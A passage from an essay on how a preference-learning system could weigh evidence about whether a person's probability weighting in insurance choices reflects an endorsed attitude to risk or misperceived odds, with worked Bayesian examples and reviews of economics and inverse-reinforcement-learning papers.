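This could explain some of the conflicts that people left unresolved in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, but so could tiredness or indifference. People also often hold misconceptions confidently, as Bernheim and colleagues note, so someone who defends a $13 price with conviction may still misunderstand the odds.

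A learner should therefore try to correct the person's sense of the odds, by letting them draw tickets or showing them a picture, before presenting the conflicting choices. If the person then changes the price before hearing any argument, misperception is the likelier cause. If they change it only after hearing that the ticket pays $5 on average, they may have had trouble with the calculation, or the argument may have persuaded them to change their attitude to risk. Asking again a few weeks later, without repeating the argument, would show whether the change lasted.

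## How could a preference learner combine the evidence?

A preference learner can rarely determine with certainty whether someone's choices reflect an attitude to risk they endorse or misperceived probabilities. It can still decide well on their behalf if it can roughly estimate how likely each explanation is and how bad it would be to act on the wrong one. To estimate how likely each explanation is, it needs a model of the answers the person would give under each.

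### A model with three parts

Suppose someone faces a 5% chance of losing $100 and would pay up to $13 for insurance that covers the whole loss. Their utility is proportional to money. A learner could model the $13 in three steps:

perceived probability: q = g(p)

decision weight: w = v(q)

stated price = $100 · w + error

Here g is the perceptual part, v is the endorsed weighting, and the error is response noise, which varies from one answer to the next. The weight w applies to the chance of the loss, as in cumulative prospect theory. The perceptual part g also includes any difficulty in turning a probability into a price, because the person would want that corrected too.

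If g and v are Prelec functions with β = 1 and exponents m and e, the learner can infer only the product m·e, here 0.65, from choices between lotteries. The same was true for Eva, whose curve could mix attitude with misperception. The learner needs to know e because the insurance is really worth $100 · v(0.05) to the person. If e is 1, the person endorses none of the weighting.

Repeating a question helps the learner estimate only the noise. If the person answers $10, $13 and $16 on three occasions, the noise has a standard deviation of $3, and the average answer has a standard error of about $1.70. Asking for a probability judgment helps the learner estimate m. Someone who shades 9% of a grid to show a 5% chance has an m of about 0.80, which leaves about 0.81 for e and makes the insurance worth about $8.75. This inference assumes that the person uses the same sense of likelihood to shade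 the grid and to name a price, which Camilleri and Newell's results call into question.

Presenting the same choice in equivalent formats also helps to estimate g, since v should not change with the wording. A riskless comparison, such as how much someone would pay to avoid a guaranteed bill for 5% of $100, helps to show whether g includes trouble with the multiplication.

Only revision gives direct evidence about e, and using that evidence requires an assumption. Benjamin and colleagues explicitly assume that people's updated, "reasoned" choices are closer to their preferences than their first choices are.

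A learner can't solve this problem by fitting a good model of perception. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) converts each stated certainty equivalent into an implied decision weight, then fits a model of noisy perception to those weights. The most flexible version fitted lottery prices much better than the alternatives, and its fitted precision was highest for probabilities near 0 and 1. But the procedure attributes the whole implied weight to perception, which amounts to setting e to 1 in advance, so a close fit isn't evidence that the person would disown the weighting.

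### An insurance decision

Now suppose the insurance costs $9. If the person endorses their weighting, buying the insurance gains them $13 − $9 = $4. If the weighting is a misperception, the insurance is worth only $5 to them, and buying it loses them $4. The learner starts by giving these two explanations equal probability. All the likelihoods that follow are invented.

The learner restates the risk by saying that, of every 100 people in this position, five lose $100 and 95 lose nothing. The person then lowers their price. If this would happen 80% of the time under misperception and 20% under endorsement, the drop favours misperception 4 to 1. The learner then shows the person both prices and the average loss, and asks which price they want to keep. They return to $13 and explain that ruling out the loss matters more to them than doing well on average. If 60% of people who endorse their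 weighting would give a reasoned defence like this, compared with 20% of those who misperceive the risk, the defence favours endorsement 3 to 1.

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds:

odds of misperception = 1 × 4 × 1/3 = 4/3

Misperception is therefore 4/7, or 57%, likely, and the expected gain from buying is:

(3/7) · $4 − (4/7) · $4 = −$0.57

The learner should decline the insurance, but only by a small margin. On this evidence the insurance is worth $8.43 on average, so a premium of $8 would have been acceptable. The starting odds matter as much as either answer. A learner that started with endorsement twice as likely as misperception would end with a 40% probability of misperception, value the insurance at $9.80 and buy it.

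The likelihoods also contain a normative assumption, which Armstrong and Mindermann say no observation can supply. Someone who thinks a restatement only leads people to abandon sensible caution would choose different likelihoods, and the person's answers would not prove that choice wrong.

### When the person endorses only part of the weighting

A fall in price followed by a good defence is slightly odd under either explanation. We would expect it from someone who dislikes the risk more than its average cost justifies and also overestimates how likely it is. The learner can add this as a third explanation, in which attitude and perception contribute equally and the insurance is worth $8.87. The next table gives all three explanations the same starting probability and again uses invented likelihoods.

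| Explanation | Chance that the price falls | Chance of a reasoned defence | Product | Probability after both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 20.7% |
| Misperceived | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 27.6% |
| Equal parts | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 51.7% |

The mixed explanation is now the most likely, and the insurance is worth $8.66 on average, so buying at $9 still loses only $0.34. At a premium of $8.50, the learner that allows for a mixture would buy, but the one that considers only the two extremes would not.

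The mixture also affects whether the learner should keep asking questions. If the weighting is either wholly endorsed or wholly mistaken, finding out which would save the person from a $4 error. If the learner were sure that the weighting was an equal mixture of the two, only 13 cents would be at stake.

People may also endorse one feature of the curve but not another. The line fitted to the example's curve has a pessimism index of about 0.05. Keeping that pessimism while removing all the insensitivity would give the 95% chance of avoiding the loss a weight of 92.5% and the loss a weight of 7.5%, so the insurance would be worth $7.50.

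Recording only that the price fell loses information about how far it fell. If the new price is the better guide, a person whose price fell from $13 to $10 should buy at $9, but a person whose price fell from $13 to $6 should refuse at that price. A learner with enough answers should estimate e directly instead of sorting people into types.

In *Risk preferences and risk perceptions in insurance experiments*, Harrison (2024) recommends fitting everyone's choices with a model that allows for probability weighting. Researchers had instead treated people as expected-utility maximizers if a test found no statistically significant probability weighting. Simulations by Brian Monroe showed that this can noticeably change the estimated gains and losses from insurance, because some of those people do weight probabilities but answer too noisily for the test to detect it.

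### Removing the weighting or accepting it

Economists have usually chosen one extreme or the other. In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) treat probability weighting and loss aversion as biases. They use prospect theory to infer a person's utilities from their answers, then recommend the decision that maximizes expected utility.

Their method matters most in medicine, where analysts ask patients to compare a health condition with a gamble. Suppose a patient says that living with a chronic condition is as good as a treatment with a 90% chance of full health and a 10% chance of death. On a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health, expected utility gives the condition a utility of 0.90. If the patient thinks of full health as a gain from the present condition and death as a loss, the corrected utility is:

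U = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + λ · w⁻(1 − p)]

Here w⁺ and w⁻ are the weighting functions for gains and losses, and λ measures loss aversion. With the median values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, the utility falls from 0.90 to 0.65. A cure for the condition then looks three and a half times as valuable.

The evidence for the correction is that it makes different methods agree. Under expected utility, asking people for a probability and asking them for a sure outcome should produce the same utilities, but they don't. The correction removed this discrepancy in the 2001 experiment. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2005) compared five methods with 65 economics students. Prospect theory again improved consistency when students compared a sure outcome with a gamble, but not when they compared two gambles, where expected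 utility already gave consistent answers. The two-gamble questions used a 35% chance, which people usually weight about correctly, so a learner could avoid some of the problem by asking questions of that kind.

Agreement between methods shows that the corrected utilities are more coherent, but not that the person would reject the weighting. The correction also uses typical parameters, so it would introduce an error for a patient who weights probabilities linearly and isn't loss averse. Bleichrodt and his co-authors propose it for cases where an analyst can't correct biases in an interactive session, so a learner that can talk to the person needs it less.

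Harrison and Ng (2016) follow the opposite policy in *Evaluating the Expected Welfare Gain from Insurance*. They estimated each participant's attitude to risk, including any probability weighting, from choices between lotteries, and used the estimates to judge 24 decisions about whether to buy insurance. A purchase counts as a gain if the cover is worth more than its premium, based on the certainty equivalent calculated with the person's own weights. By this standard, the person in the example gains $4 by buying at $9 and makes a mistake by refusing.

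Harrison describes how an experimenter could act on such estimates. Some of the 111 participants lost from nearly every insurance decision. If the experimenter had stopped offering insurance halfway through to those who had lost overall by then, the group's total gain would have been 108% higher. But this calculation holds only if the participants endorse the weights. If the weights came from misperception, the experimenter would sometimes withdraw the offer from people who were choosing well and keep it open to people who were choosing badly.

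Harrison calls the 2001 correction "normatively illogical", because it estimates a utility function on the assumption that the person weights probabilities and then uses it as if they didn't. Harrison thinks an analyst who wants to judge people by expected utility should find the expected-utility function that best fits their choices. That would be more consistent, but it can build the distortion into the utility function. To fit the $13 price without weighting, the function must make losing $13 one-twentieth as bad as losing $100. It would then value the insurance at $13 even if the person had misjudged the 5%. If the weighting is a mistake, it makes sense to separate it from utility before discarding it.

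Harrison separates weighting from beliefs, and remarks that an analyst might respect someone's pessimism about the odds without respecting a mistaken belief about what the odds are. Data from real insurance choices seldom allow this separation. In 2013, Levon Barseghyan and co-workers found strong overweighting of claim probabilities in people's choices of deductibles, but acknowledged that mistaken beliefs about risk could produce the same result. Participants in laboratory experiments are told the odds, so they know the number, but they may still have only a blurred sense of what it means.

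| Treatment of the weighting | Value of the insurance | Average gain from buying at $9 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept all of it | $13.00 | $4.00 |
| Remove all of it | $5.00 | −$4.00 |
| Keep the pessimism only | $7.50 | −$1.50 |
| Weigh two explanations by the evidence | $8.43 | −$0.57 |
| Weigh three explanations by the evidence | $8.66 | −$0.34 |

The two extreme policies give opposite advice at any premium between $5 and $13, and each is right whenever its assumption holds. Weighing the explanations takes more effort and depends on likelihoods that nobody has yet measured well, but it lets the person's answers affect the decision.

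### Choosing the next question

People tire of questions, so a learner should ask the most informative ones. *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liu and Wei, 2026) starts with a finite list of candidate weighting functions, all treated as equally likely, and updates their probabilities after each answer. The method usually picks the next question to best separate the two leading candidates. Occasionally it uses two random candidates instead, so that an early mistake doesn't exclude the right one. It measures how well a question separates two candidates by multiplying their regrets. A candidate's regret is how much worse the option chosen under the other candidate scores, by the first candidate's weighting, than the option chosen under its own.

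Suppose the leading candidates are the inverse-S curve, under which the insurance is worth $13, and linear weighting, under which it is worth $5. For a premium x between $5 and $13, the power of the question is (13 − x)(x − 5), which is 7 at $6 and reaches its maximum of 16 at $9. At $14 the power is zero, because both candidates predict that the person would refuse.

If the person's answers show that they give a 5% chance of loss a weight of about 13%, linear weighting is ruled out. A new rival might be w(p) = p^0.68, which also gives 13% at that point but overweights every chance of a loss. More questions about 5% risks would not distinguish it from the inverse-S curve. The two curves differ at a 95% chance of losing $100, where the inverse-S makes insurance worth $86.50 and the rival makes it worth $96.57. The best question is therefore whether the person would pay about $91.50 to avoid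 that risk. *Theory as data compression* (2026) shows that a model's flexibility depends on the questions as well as on its formula, so a badly balanced set of questions can favour one model over another.

Other methods choose which situations or questions a person responds to. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let a robot create situations in which a person's response is likely to rule out distorted probabilities that earlier responses left open. Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, found in simulations that well-designed questions identified a person's risk aversion much faster than random ones. They consider only coherent risk measures, though, which exclude inverse-S probability weighting.

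Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026), in *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, estimate the value function and the weighting functions together, using each answer to narrow the set of possible functions. They then plan for the worst case in that set, a cautious rule that suits a regulator deciding how much capital a firm should hold. The rule doesn't help with the choice about the $9 insurance, because buying it wrongly and refusing it wrongly both cost $4. Zhang and colleagues also require the weighting functions to have an inverse-S shape and treat that shape as part of the preference.

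None of these methods can tell Clara, who endorses her weighting, from David, who misperceives the odds, because every question about lotteries has a power of zero to distinguish them. The learner has to consider candidate explanations for the weighting curves as well as the curves themselves, and its questions have to include restatements and requests for reasons.

The learner can then choose questions by how much they would improve its decision. If endorsement and misperception are equally likely, buying at $9 gains nothing on average. Suppose the learner restates the risk first. Half the time the price will stay the same, which makes endorsement 80% likely, and buying will gain $2.40 on average. Otherwise the learner will refuse to buy and gain nothing. Restating the risk is therefore worth $1.20 on average. By the same reasoning, asking for a defence is worth $0.80, so the learner should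 restate the risk first.

Once the price has fallen, asking for a defence can't change this decision, because even a good defence raises the insurance's value only to $8.43, which is below the premium. The learner in the example could therefore have stopped after one question. If the premium had been $8, a defence could have changed the decision, so it would have been worth asking for.

### What these methods assume about errors

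Chen and colleagues assume that people respond optimally. If a response permanently rules out some candidates, a single mistake can exclude the true one. Cheng and colleagues make the same assumption in theory, but they lower a candidate's probability gradually according to how badly it fits the responses, which offers some protection against mistakes.

Liu and colleagues allow for errors from tiredness, near-indifference or poor self-knowledge. They prove that their method finds the right candidate if it is on the list and, on every question, the person's chance of choosing the option they truly prefer exceeds one half by some fixed margin. Random slips satisfy this condition, but misperception doesn't. If David really wants to pay no more than the average loss, he should refuse insurance at $9, but he will usually buy it because the risk seems to him to be 13%. With more questions, the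 learner will put increasing weight on the wrong attitude.

Even when people's mistakes are random, a learner can become too confident. In Liu and colleagues' method, each answer that separates two candidates multiplies the odds between them by e^κ, where e is about 2.718 and κ is a learning rate set by the analyst. If people choose their preferred option 70% of the time, the correct factor is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, so three answers in the same direction justify odds of about 13 to 1. With κ = 3, the method would give odds of about 8,100 to 1.

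Noise can also bias the average perceived probability. Suppose someone's sense of a 5% chance is equally likely to be one unit too high or too low in log odds. They will perceive it as either 12.5% or 1.9%, which averages 7.2%. A learner that assumed errors in the perceived probability cancel out would mistake this noise for overweighting.

*Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) examines a related problem in comparisons like Allais's. When people make random errors in weighting probabilities, the average error differs between the two pairs of options unless those errors are correlated in exactly the right way with errors in valuing the outcomes. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) shows that noise can make the more risk-averse of two people choose the safer option less often. This can happen because greater risk aversion may shrink the measured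 difference between two options, which makes the choice more random. The problem remains when noise differs between people or is greater for harder comparisons. A learner therefore shouldn't infer someone's caution directly from how often they choose the safer option.

### Repeated evidence, leading questions and defaults

Multiplying odds is correct only if each answer adds new information. Suppose the learner restates the risk again as one ball in 20, and the person repeats their lower price. If the learner counted each fall in price as 4 to 1 evidence for misperception, and then included the defence, it would conclude that misperception is 84% likely. But someone who remembers their lower price will probably repeat it whatever the explanation. If they would repeat it 95% of the time under misperception and 80% under endorsement, the second fall multiplies the odds by only 1.19, and misperception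 is 61% likely. The insurance is then worth $8.10, but a learner that treated the falls as independent would value it at $6.26 and turn it down at $7.50.

Different kinds of evidence can also share a cause. Tiredness may lead a person to misjudge the probability, change their price between formats and fail to explain the change. It helps to ask on different days and to include some questions with known answers to detect when the person has stopped concentrating.

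The wording of a restatement can itself persuade people to change their answer. "Did you realise that this insurance loses you $4 on average?" could lead people to lower their price even if they endorse their weighting. Suppose 90% of those who misperceive the risk and 60% of those who don't would lower their price. A lower price then favours misperception by only 1.5 to 1. After the same defence, endorsement is 67% likely, the insurance is worth $10.33, and the learner should buy it. Using the 4 to 1 ratio from the neutral wording would reverse the decision.

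Benjamin and colleagues asked people to reconsider even answers that already agreed, which partly guards against leading them. A learner could go further by leading people in both directions, on different occasions or with different people. If a remark about average losses lowers the price people will pay and a remark about peace of mind raises it by as much, neither change reveals much about what they want.

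Defaults create a slower version of the same problem. If a learner buys the insurance and renews it each year unless the person objects, it may come to treat silence as endorsement. Suppose people would let the insurance renew 95% of the time if they endorsed their weighting and 85% of the time if they didn't. One renewal would be almost no evidence of endorsement. But if the learner counted ten renewals as independent decisions, they would favour endorsement 3 to 1, even though the person may never have thought about it again.

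Inertia isn't always a mistake, however. Harrison discusses a 2013 study in which Benjamin Handel compared a firm's existing employees, who kept their old health plans after better ones became available, with new employees, who had to make an active choice. Handel attributed the difference to inertia, but Harrison argues that people may dislike changes in cover from year to year, or wrongly believe that the plans differ in other ways. In a related survey, 20% of employees wrongly thought that a more comprehensive plan gave better access to doctors and treatments, and another 30% weren't sure.

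A learner should therefore give little weight to renewals that it arranged itself. It can occasionally ask the person to choose with no option preselected, and check what they believe the insurance covers. It should also ask the most they would pay before mentioning the premium or what they paid last year, since otherwise they may repeat a figure the learner gave them.
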